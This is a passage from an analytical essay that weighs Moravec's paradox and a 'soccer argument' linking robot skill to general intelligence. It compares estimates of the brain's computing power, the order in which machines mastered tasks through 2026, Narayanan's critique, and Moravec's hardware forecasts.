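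A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires, and the computing power needed depends on how much of the cell's chemistry the model includes. Carlsmith compares several models, each applied to 10^11 neurons. Simulating the whole brain with the simple units of an ordinary artificial neural network, updated a hundred times a second, takes about 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many realistic firing patterns with 13 operations per millisecond, takes about 10^15. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, take about 10^17. One research group trained a deep neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and using that network for every neuron would take about 10^21.

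Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley level is probably more than is needed, because simpler models have been fairly successful at predicting when neurons fire. He expects many computational neuroscientists to agree, but notes that the field has no consensus. Some experts told him that views on this question, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling or the tradition in which a scientist trained.

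Learning adds uncertainty. Synapses change strength, neurons change their electrical properties, and new connections grow. Carlsmith guesses that the computation needed for these processes fits within the same range, partly because many of them are slow. Some of this computation may not matter for the soccer argument, since a robot can learn on another computer before the match. It matters more for general intelligence, which includes the ability to learn new tasks.

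Carlsmith's other methods give roughly compatible answers. One starts from EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories using about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, a rate at which the network would use about 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up to the brain, he guessed what fraction of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computing a fully human-level classifier would need. He calls these guesses "very made-up." His middle values give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain.

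Another method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The computing power needed to match the brain could be higher, because the brain may not work by anything like ordinary arithmetic, but several experts were confident that it is far lower.

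Carlsmith also mentions, but did not check, estimates based on how fast the brain moves information. The organisation AI Impacts counted spikes crossing synapses as if they were steps in a standard test of computer communication. Supercomputers that match the brain's estimated score on that test usually have 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
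| Moravec | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Sandberg, corrected | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Sandberg | Spikes between cortical columns | 10^16 |
| Carlsmith | Spikes, firing decisions and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith | Neural-network models of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Carlsmith | Image classifiers and visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Erdil | Synapses and firing rates | 10^14 to 10^16 |

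Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10% likely that a computer would need more than 10^21. Most higher figures are for copying a brain in detail, which is much harder than doing what it does. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, for example, quotes a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom, which estimated that emulating a human brain would take 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons and 10^25 for a simulation that includes the cells' metabolism.

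### The share for seeing and moving

If sensorimotor work takes up about half of the brain's computing power, the robot's computer would be only a factor of two short of a brain, whatever the brain's total. A share of a few per cent would be a much bigger problem for the soccer argument.

Neuron counts seem to favour step 2 strongly. The cerebellum, which helps to time and coordinate movement, contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 80%, although it makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass. Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex has another 1 to 10% of the neurons. Vision takes up roughly a quarter of the cortex's surface, and the areas that command movement take up somewhat less than a tenth. Since the cortex has about a fifth of the brain's neurons, the movement areas add only 1 or 2%.

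Counting the whole cerebellum as sensorimotor and using the upper value for vision gives a high estimate for the sensorimotor share of 80% + 10% + 1%, or about 90%. Leaving out the cerebellum and using the lower value for vision gives a low estimate of 1% + 1%, or about 2%.

The low estimate is hard to believe, because damage to the cerebellum mainly disrupts movement. But the high one is too generous. Much of the human cerebellum connects to parts of the cortex that deal with language and planning, so not all of its neurons serve movement. An estimate based on mass falls in between. The cortex and its wiring make up about four-fifths of the brain's mass. If a third of that serves vision and movement, it contributes about 26%, and adding the cerebellum brings the total to a little over a third of the brain's mass.

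A neuron count can be misleading because neurons differ so much in size and activity. Most neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which are tiny and receive only about four inputs each. Seventy billion of them have 280 billion inputs, less than 1% of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Their outputs go to larger cells with many more synapses, but even including those, the cerebellum probably has only a few per cent of the total. If computing depends on the number of spikes crossing synapses, as Carlsmith's main method assumes, the cerebellum could account for a small part of the brain's computing even though it has 80% of the neurons.

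A few people have lived without a cerebellum. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had come to hospital with dizziness and nausea. Scans showed that she had no cerebellum. She did not walk unaided until she was seven, had never run or jumped, and still walked unsteadily. Other people could not understand her speech until she was about six, and she still had a mild slur. She was married and had a daughter.

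Her case fits the idea that general intelligence needs only a minority of the brain's neurons. It also shows that a person can walk, though badly, without most of the neurons that normally help with movement. She could not have played soccer, which is some evidence that the cerebellum does work that the game requires. But her brain developed without a cerebellum, so other parts may have taken over some of its functions, and doctors publish such cases because they are surprising. We can't infer from them how much computing the missing tissue would have done.

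It is also hard to divide the brain into separate shares for seeing, moving and thinking. Carlsmith notes that the visual cortex takes part in motor processing, prediction and learning, and that neuroscientists have moved away from the idea that each region of the cortex specialises in one task. A person imagining how a piece of furniture will fit through a door is probably using some of the same tissue that tracks a ball. If reasoning uses sensorimotor tissue in this way, adding the shares together would count some tissue twice. That helps the soccer argument a little, because it suggests that reasoning needs less computing power of its own.

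Step 2 is therefore roughly right if "a large share" means a third or more. A robot with a third of the brain's computing power would fall short of the whole brain by a factor of three, which would hardly weaken the argument. If the true share were nearer 2%, the argument would be weaker, because the robot would fall short by a factor of fifty.

### Whether machines need what brains use

These estimates assume that the amount of computation a brain uses helps predict how much a machine needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of AI, thinks it is almost no help. In his 2021 dialogue, he points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that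 comparing their computation looks more reasonable only because people know less about how either would use it.

The analogy seems to go too far. The energy a computer needs per operation has fallen enormously since the first electronic machines, while a given program takes roughly the same number of operations on any of them. Operations therefore measure the work more directly than watts do. But Yudkowsky is right that the number of operations depends on the program.

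ESRogs, a commenter on the dialogue, gave what is probably the best reply, which is that researchers can estimate the ratio between the computing power a brain uses and what a machine needs, like any other unknown. They can look at how much computing power past and present systems used to match people at various tasks, then see how the ratio varies between tasks and over time. This would give a useful range instead of a single number.

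Chess illustrates such measurements. In the same comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano reported that modern chess algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. He also noted that the old algorithms could not reach the 2015 standard of play just by running on faster machines. So for some levels of skill, there may be no ratio to measure until someone finds a better algorithm.

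Yudkowsky is confident that a machine could match a human mind with fewer operations than a brain usefully performs. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second can take at most about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of things in parallel. A fast chip can imitate parallel steps by doing them one after another, but a brain can't speed up a long sequence by spreading it over more neurons. Moravec had made a similar point in the peer commentary, where he wrote that the brain is stuck with very slow components and that more specialised methods of control seemed much better for robots with fast processors.

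If a machine needs less computing power than a brain does, then a robot with as much computing power as a brain certainly has enough for general intelligence. But the robot may also need less for soccer, which is the doubt about step 1. The argument works only if the reduction for soccer isn't much larger than the reduction for reasoning.

Erdil argues that the saving on soccer should be the smaller of the two, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving and much less time to improve abstract reasoning. The brain's methods for catching a ball should then be close to the best available, and engineers would struggle to match them with less computing power. Its methods for algebra are probably poor, so a machine could do much better.

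The evidence from movement doesn't fit these estimates well. Suppose a brain needs Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and movement takes about 15% of it, roughly the share of brain mass in the cerebellum and the cortex's movement areas. Movement would then take 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about ten thousand times what a whole-body planner uses. Some of the gap must arise because the planner commands only about twenty joints, while a person coordinates hundreds of muscles and keeps learning while moving. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of ten thousand.

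The evidence from vision is less clear. The visual cortex, at 1 to 10% of the same total, would use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least a thousand times the 10^10 that EfficientNet-B2 uses. But if only 1% of the visual cortex's capacity is used to classify images, and if fully matching people would take a hundred times the computing, as in Carlsmith's middle case, the machine would need 10^12 FLOP/s for a job that takes the brain 10^11 to 10^12. The brain would then be as efficient as the machine, or possibly more so.

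A machine might be able to play soccer with a thousandth of the computing power that a person's brain devotes to it, or it might need about as much as the brain does. If a thousandth is enough, step 1 would fail unless machines could also do reasoning with a similarly small fraction of the brain's computing power, and a robot's skill at soccer doesn't show whether they could.

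## The order in which machines mastered tasks

Anatomy and skill at soccer don't show how much computing power reasoning needs, and the history of AI may not either. Machines could choose good chess moves decades before they could reliably pick up the pieces. This history is the main evidence for the difficulty claim, and people often treat it as evidence for the resource claim too.

### From checkers to the Riemann hypothesis

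Moravec recounts that by 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. Robot arms in the early 1970s took hours to find a few blocks and did worse than a six-month-old child. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon's chess computers played at the level of the hundred best people in the world, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion. Computers surpassed people by the widest margin in arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi to 707 digits by hand, finishing in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a new computer calculated more than a billion digits of pi during a few months of testing.

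Computers became much better at recognising objects in photographs around 2012, when researchers began training deep neural networks on graphics processors. Chatbots that spoke fluent English came next, and Erdil observed in December 2024 that engineers had built these before autonomous robots.

Mathematical research followed in 2026. A few years earlier, people had mocked language models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases.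 Only 21% were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many candidates.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and announced the next day that every step was valid, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

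### What robots could do in late 2026

Robots also improved quickly, but unevenly. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The winner a year earlier took more than twenty seconds, according to CP24's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026). The sprinters braked poorly and slammed into a thick mat beyond the finish line. Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) describes other robots that collapsed as soon as the starting pistol fired.

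The Games also included housework. *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) describes a contest in which robots from 38 teams had to tidy a living room, fold clothes, wash and hang laundry, and interrupt their work to take in a parcel. If a person intervened, the organisers treated the whole run as remote control and gave it half weight. *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that in a restaurant contest, a humanoid picked up a snack with tongs, put it in a microwave and turned the dial. An engineer at the robot maker Unitree told Yicai Global that robots in such contests had stopped partway through a movement, misidentified objects and failed to grasp them.

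No robot can yet do a household's laundry reliably from basket to ironing board. In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University explains that this is harder than sprinting because a running track is predictable, whereas lifting one corner of a T-shirt moves the rest of it. Frandino reports on a San Francisco company betting on humanoids as home cleaners in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (2026). Experts told CBS News that such robots would take years to become widespread (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, 2026).

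Some of the delay is due to the limits of robot hands. A human hand has about two dozen degrees of freedom and some 17,000 touch sensors. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, notes that some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, but none matches the human combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. A faster computer would not stop a robot from dropping a sleeve if its fingertips can't feel the cloth slipping.

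| Task | When machines matched or passed people |
|---|---|
| Multiplying ten-digit numbers | 1950s |
| Chess | 1997 |
| Outlining objects in photographs | 2010s |
| Conversation in fluent English | By 2024 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 2025 |
| Running 100 metres | August 2026 |
| Famous open problems in mathematics | Autumn 2026 |
| A household's laundry | Not yet by October 2026 |

Moravec expected a different order. In 1991 he forecast that robots would be cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010, and that engineers would give them human-level reasoning only in the 2030s. He also grouped common sense with perception as a task for which computers were a million times too weak. In September 2026, Newman wrote that language models, which had learned mostly from text, were making great strides in reasoning, judgement and common sense.

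The tasks in the table don't divide neatly into thinking and moving, since robots could outrun every human before they could do the washing. Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild AI, offered an explanation at a conference that Gordon (2025) covered in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*. Pathak showed a video of a robot skipping along a pavement and said that "apart from the ground, the robot is not interacting with anything." A person who picks up a bottle or climbs stairs uses vision to correct the movement continuously. Pathak has a commercial interest in this explanation, since he sells robot software meant to supply that ability, but Fung makes much the same distinction.

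Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) that a humanoid is rarely the best robot for a job. To pick up a block and put it somewhere else, a robot on a stable wheeled base mostly has to plan positions. A humanoid also has to plan forces, velocities and accelerations, or it may fall over. The difficulty of moving a block therefore depends on the robot's body.

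### Why evolution might explain the order

Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had much longer to improve seeing and moving than abstract thought, which may be less than 100,000 years old. In *Mind Children* he wrote that "we are all prodigious olympians in perceptual and motor areas," but people don't notice how good they are because everyone else is equally good.

Erdil thinks this is partly right, but that a skill's age alone does not explain how hard it is to automate. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. An animal gains little from communicating very well if the rest of its species communicates poorly, so there was little selection pressure on communication for most of its history. Erdil therefore expects a skill to be hard to automate if it is old and being better at it has greatly improved an animal's chances of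 surviving and reproducing. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while the reasoning that sets people apart from chimpanzees is too new to meet the first. Even when a skill meets both, more time improves it only if evolution had better designs left to find.

Erdil also explains why the paradox is surprising. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, and strong natural selection for a skill leaves people nearly equal at it. One mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, but nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as the average, so mathematics looks harder than digestion. Erdil suggests using this to forecast what machines will master. The larger the gap between the typical person and the best after the same amount of training, the sooner machines should be able to do the task.

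This rule can mislead, because people may also be equally good at a task that is easy. Almost every adult can play tic-tac-toe without losing, and so can a very short program. It is also hard to compare people with equal training at seeing or walking, because everyone practises all day from infancy. The large gap in skill between professional and amateur soccer players may not mean that soccer is easy to automate, because professionals have also trained for much longer.

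The sprinting record is a problem for the evolutionary explanation. Running is much older than folding clothes and has often decided whether an animal lived, but robots mastered it first. Erdil could reasonably reply that a sprint on a flat track is only a small part of what a gazelle does, and that folding a shirt relies on eyes and hands shaped by long selection. But if "old skill" can include folding laundry and exclude sprinting, the theory predicts little unless someone specifies in advance which old abilities a new task will require.

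### How much a genome can hold

Moravec described the sensory and motor parts of the brain as containing a billion years of experience of the world. Erdil's genome argument limits how much of that experience a person can inherit. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds

3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits, or about 750 megabytes.

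Erdil's figure of about 400 megabytes is close to what one bit per base pair would give. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion, because the estimate of 100 terabytes for the brain's memory is still about 130,000 times the corrected figure.

So the genome can't contain a separate setting for each synapse. Erdil infers that it specifies the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and that each person learns the rest. On this view, evolution's role was more like the work of the engineers who decide how to build and train a neural network than like the training itself.

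The argument doesn't rule out inherited skills, because a short description can produce a large structure that follows a pattern. A foal can walk within hours of birth, before it has had time to learn much. The kicking policy of Xu and colleagues would probably fit in a few megabytes, so a genome would have room for a motor program that size. But the argument suggests that people inherit an efficient way of learning to move more than they inherit the finished skill.

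Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses the brain to list what should be enough for a machine to do any cognitive task a person can do:

- about 10^15 FLOP/s of running compute
- about 10^24 FLOP of training compute
- as much data as a person takes in while learning
- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes

The last figure comes from the size of the genome and is presumably below 750 megabytes, because much of our DNA has nothing to do with learning. Erdil thought AI developers already had the first three for most tasks and lacked only the algorithm. If so, a soccer robot with as much computing power as a brain could still be missing the most important part of general intelligence.

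Erdil also estimated how long the search for the algorithm might take. He assumed that finding it would require between the amount of computing already used on AI, which he put at 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP, and 10^45 FLOP, a physical upper limit on what evolution could have used. He gave each power of ten in that range the same probability. If the total computing used on AI grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three more powers of ten out of 15 to 19, which gives a 16 to 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halved this to allow for errors in the model and arrived at 10%. He expected the true chance to be higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal probabilities, which has little evidence for or against it.

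### Erdil's predictions two years later

In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to automate four kinds of work first, partly or completely: abstract reasoning in mathematics and science (including AI research), software engineering, art that needs no physical skill (such as novels and music), and large parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected AI to take longer to automate the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

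The prediction about mathematics was right but not obvious. An influential 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues had concluded that tasks requiring scientific skills were less exposed to automation by language models. Erdil argued the opposite in March 2025, saying that the human brain has no very efficient method for scientific reasoning. Within two years, models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

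The Riemann proof also supports the prediction about software. Williams says its 17 million lines are probably more Lean than people have ever written. But Lean code is a special case because a program can check whether it is correct, while much of a software engineer's job is to work out what the customer wants. The predictions about art and management are hard to score because Erdil did not say how much of the work AI would have to do. He expected AI to make managers more productive, not to replace them.

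So far Erdil has also been right about manual work. In September 2026, Newman wrote that robots still had to master the kind of planning needed to plumb a bathroom or repair an engine, and that virtually all the visible progress in AI was in work that can be done inside a computer.

This record is good, but it is weak evidence about evolution. Everything on Erdil's early list is screen work, for which AI developers have huge amounts of text and code to train on. Someone who had never heard of Moravec could have made the same predictions from the supply of data, which Erdil also takes into account. In-person jobs that need little dexterity would be a better test. Erdil expects pharmacists' work to be easier to automate than mechanics' work. If it turned out to be equally hard, the reason would probably be the difficulty of working in the physical world at all, not how long ago the skills evolved.

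### Narayanan's critique

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, Narayanan mainly objects that the sample of tasks is unfair. To illustrate, suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of four groups: easy for both people and AI, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. Across all 400, difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for AI. But suppose researchers discuss only 5 tasks from each of the first two groups, because the easy ones are dull and the hard ones are hopeless, and 90 from each of the others. Among those 190 tasks, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI is about −0.9, which makes Moravec's paradox look like a general law.

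Narayanan's examples of neglected tasks include identifying hit songs and reading undeciphered scripts. Computer scientists have also shown that thousands of problems are NP-complete. This gives them strong mathematical reasons to expect that no efficient method can solve these problems exactly, so researchers usually work on approximate versions.

Narayanan's objection is stronger against Moravec's paradox as a general rule than against the historical record. The selection of examples can explain why people talk about chess and block-stacking, but not why engineers solved chess first.

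*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that the paradox encourages both alarm about superhuman reasoning and false comfort about robots, since people assume that progress in robotics will be slow. Computer vision was a standard example of a task that is easy for people and hard for machines until it improved suddenly around 2012. Most of the ideas behind deep learning dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, and Narayanan attributes the delay to the need for graphics processors. A similar breakthrough could happen in robotics.

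The sprint times support this warning, since they fell by more than half in a year. But vision is further from solved than Narayanan suggests. Machines became good at naming what is in a photograph, but a robot also has to pick out an object in a crowded scene, see where to grasp it and judge where it is safe to step, and Newman says these problems are still unsolved.

Narayanan's most vulnerable claim is about reasoning. Going beyond the point about closed domains such as chess, Narayanan writes that reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, is "still very much unsolved", and suggests that superhuman AI reasoning may be a myth. Narayanan cites IBM's Watson as an earlier warning, since it did very well in narrow demonstrations but failed in real-world use.

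The mathematics results later in 2026 count strongly against this. Mathematics is like a closed domain in having fixed rules and proofs that Lean can check, but a mathematician doesn't choose from a short list of legal moves, as a chess player does. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used it in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and Sauer called both solutions "deeply creative." OpenAI also didn't depend on Lean for every result. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs by 10 October, and OpenAI had withdrawn only three of the full set.

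Narayanan's idea about what limits reasoning holds up better. He argues that AI improves where it can get quick and accurate feedback, and that nobody can grade millions of legal arguments the way a computer can score millions of chess games. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, so if he is right, AI should succeed there before it succeeds in other kinds of research. The results therefore don't show that AI can replace lawyers. Even in mathematics, experts still have work to do. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who came to understand the new ideas would eventually find some.

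Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill. The abilities that human reasoning builds on evolved in animal brains over hundreds of millions of years, and perhaps nobody can learn to reason without them. Pathak similarly called physical interaction the root of human general intelligence. If they are right, the soccer argument would be stronger, because a robot that could see and move like a person would already have most of what it needed to think.

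Models that have never kicked a ball or picked up a cup can prove theorems, so it now seems that a reasoner does not need a body of its own. Reasoning may still depend on knowledge of the physical world. The models learned from text written by people with bodies, and they may have picked up from it much of what people learn by seeing and moving. If so, a machine can get that knowledge without doing the computation that catching or kicking requires.

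### What the order says about computing power

The dates in this record, and even their order, depend partly on which methods engineers used. Programs could multiply long numbers in the 1950s, decades before they could hold a conversation. Language models were fluent before they could multiply reliably, because multiplication is a poor match for a system trained to predict text.

The record still supports a modest form of the difficulty claim. For about sixty years, engineers using very different methods have found it harder to build machines that handle ordinary objects in ordinary rooms than machines that solve formal problems. Researchers worked hard on both, so their interests alone probably don't explain the difference.

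The order in which engineers solved two tasks doesn't show which takes more computation to run. Moravec's figure for Deep Blue's chess chips comes to 3 × 10^12 instructions a second. The kicking policy of Xu and colleagues came 28 years later and, judging by the size of its input and layers, has perhaps two million connections. Running it fifty times a second takes about 2 × 10^8 operations a second, not counting the work of finding the ball in the camera images. Chess, the task engineers solved first, used roughly ten thousand times as much computing as the kicking policy.

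The 2026 mathematics results fit the same pattern. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's October results took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. If the model uses 100 billion connections for each token, at two operations per connection, then processing ten million tokens in three hours would take about 2 × 10^14 operations a second. That is within the range of estimates for a whole human brain and a million times what the kicking policy uses.

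Neither comparison tests the resource claim quite fairly, because the policy only kicks a ball at a goal and often fails, while Deep Blue and OpenAI's model outperformed the best people. A robot that could compete in an amateur match would need more computing than that policy, but the recorded dates don't show how much more.

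## Whether robots improved as computers did

Another of Moravec's historical arguments was that robots improved little while researchers' computers stayed at one speed, then improved quickly once the computers got faster. If a lack of computing power was what held robots back, a skilful robot would be a sign of a powerful computer, and the soccer argument depends on this.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

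By Moravec's account, computing power in general grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the computers that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Laboratories had less money after early results disappointed their funders, so as electronics improved, they bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. A computer of roughly this speed cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $1,000 by 1990, so many more researchers had their own.

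In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) calculated that the standard AI computer was about a million times too slow to see as people do. He compared AI researchers to the aircraft pioneers who had only steam engines. "With enough power anything will fly," but an inventor with a weak engine has to find an almost perfect wing.

After 1990 the speed of researchers' computers roughly doubled every year. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, describes what research robots could do at each stage:

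| Date | Computing power | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1 MIPS | Cross 30 metres of obstacles in five hours |
| Early 1990s | 10 MIPS | Map a network of corridors while driving through it |
| Mid-1990s | 100 MIPS | Navigate office corridors, sometimes for days between mistakes |
| 2000 | 1,000 MIPS | Build a detailed three-dimensional map of a room |

The robots of 1980 and 2000 are easy to compare because both made a map from about twenty sets of stereo images. The older program located a few dozen corners of objects. The newer one, with a thousand times the speed and memory, divided the room into eight million cells and found about 100,000 of them occupied.

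Robots improved because of better algorithms as well as faster hardware. In 1992 Moravec's laboratory found shortcuts that cut the computation needed for three-dimensional mapping by a factor of a hundred. Without them, the mapping program of 2000 would have needed 100,000 MIPS, and the laboratory would have waited almost seven more years for such a computer if computing power doubled every year.

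Moravec also liked to say that mobile robots could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but were driving across countries in the 1990s, a comparison that exaggerates the improvement. He estimated that following a road takes about 100 MIPS, while even a rough sense of three-dimensional space takes 1,000. People build roads to be easy to follow, so a robot may need less computing power to cross a country than to cross a cluttered room. On Carnegie Mellon's 1995 drive across the United States, the computer only steered, and people worked the accelerator and brakes.

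### The exchange with Hanson and Duch

In the 1998 peer commentary, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computers were supposed to determine how fast AI advanced. If the typical researcher's computer did, he argued, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If the fastest computer that any AI researcher could use did, Moravec had to show that nobody had used a faster one before 1990. Hanson thought some had used Connection Machines, which contained thousands of small processors.

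Moravec replied that AI research could never afford a serious supercomputer, and that Connection Machines were much less useful than they looked. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. Because the processors were slow to exchange data, he never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop computer already ran at 20. He agreed that giving everyone's equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have put them about seven years ahead, but he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic this would still have been worth doing, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers leaves each of them with ten times as much.

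Moravec then made a simple model of the trade-off, with these assumptions:

- A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a standard computer.
- The standard computer does 100 MIPS in year 1, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year.
- Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times as much.

A million is about 2^20, so 1,000 researchers with standard computers have to wait until about year 20 for enough computing power. If the funder fires seven-eighths of them and gives the rest eight times the computing power, those who remain need three fewer doublings and have enough in year 17. Ten researchers with a supercomputer each could have enough in year 14.

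Moravec's prices allow more than this. The total budget of $200 million a year comes to $1.6 million for each of the 125 remaining researchers. After paying each researcher's salary, the funder has $1.5 million per researcher left for computing, which buys fifteen times the standard power and moves the date to year 16.

But the model calculates only when the hardware will be fast enough. Moravec added the condition that the remaining researchers must make all the necessary discoveries by then. A thousand people working for 20 years put in 20,000 years of work, whereas 125 people working for 17 years put in about 2,100. Because many discoveries depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets," he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error.

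Hanson answered that a complete model would have to include how many trials AI requires and how that number depends on both researchers and computers. If extra researchers were always as productive as the first ones, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people. That plan would probably fail because researchers build on one another's results. If so, the time research takes also limits progress, however fast the computers are.

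Hanson's objection about knowledge was harder to answer. Moravec's examples of progress that followed computer speed were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. According to Hanson, many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they thought faster computers were needed, and had instead chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Progress in Moravec's examples might therefore have followed computer speed only because of how he chose them. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up gathering the knowledge that Moravec agreed was needed, and Moravec did not answer directly. He accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received computers capable of 100 trillion operations a second, but thought that computing power determined the rate of progress under the conditions of the time.

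Włodzisław Duch called speed only one necessary condition and gave the "fifth generation" AI project as an example. Its developers had emphasised how many logical inferences their machines would make each second, but little came of it. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, while he estimated that AI researchers' computers had been a hundred million times too weak. This is a good reason to think that early AI researchers could not have succeeded, but Duch had not denied that speed was necessary. Size is not enough by itself, since elephants have brains several times as large as ours, as Moravec had noted in 1978.

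### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec forecast both when computers would reach a given speed and what robots would then be able to do. If computers reached that speed on schedule but robots still couldn't do what he predicted, something besides computing power was limiting them.

In 2000 Moravec still expected the reptile-like general-purpose robots of his 1991 forecast by about 2010, now with a "lizardlike" 5,000 MIPS. He expected them to do almost any simple chore once someone had written the program. Computers were fast enough by then. A 2010 desktop processor with four cores, each completing three billion instructions a second, did 12,000 MIPS. But the robots were not ready, and the research group Epoch AI reports that in 2026 most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects are still done by robots largely in the laboratory. Warehouse picking is the clearest exception, because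 companies can design a warehouse around the robot.

The forecast looks more accurate if "lizardlike" refers only to movement, since lizards can't do chores either. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot BigDog had walked over rubble and snow by 2010, although a person usually steered it. Moravec was also right that the first mass-market home robots would be small vacuum cleaners that learn their way around and return to a dock to recharge.

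His other main forecast was that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the human brain, before 2030. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how he arrived at this forecast. In 1974 he thought a trillion operations a second would be enough, and that a crash programme costing a few billion dollars could reach that within about ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised the estimate to 10 trillion and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again, to 100 trillion, but computing had become cheaper faster than he expected, so he forecast that a $1,000 computer would reach it by about 2030.

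The forecast has roughly come true for raw arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in 2022 for $1,600, or about $900 in 1998 money. It can do about 80 trillion operations a second at standard precision, and several times as many at the lower precision that neural networks often use. But a fast home processor does only a few hundred thousand MIPS, so it is still hundreds of times too slow to meet the forecast in the general-purpose instructions that Moravec counted. Arithmetic is the fairer measure today because neural networks do little else.

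Memory is much further behind. Moravec thought a brain-equivalent computer would need 100 terabytes, and the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about 4,000 times less. AI data-centre chips have more memory but cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

### Training thousands of simulated robots

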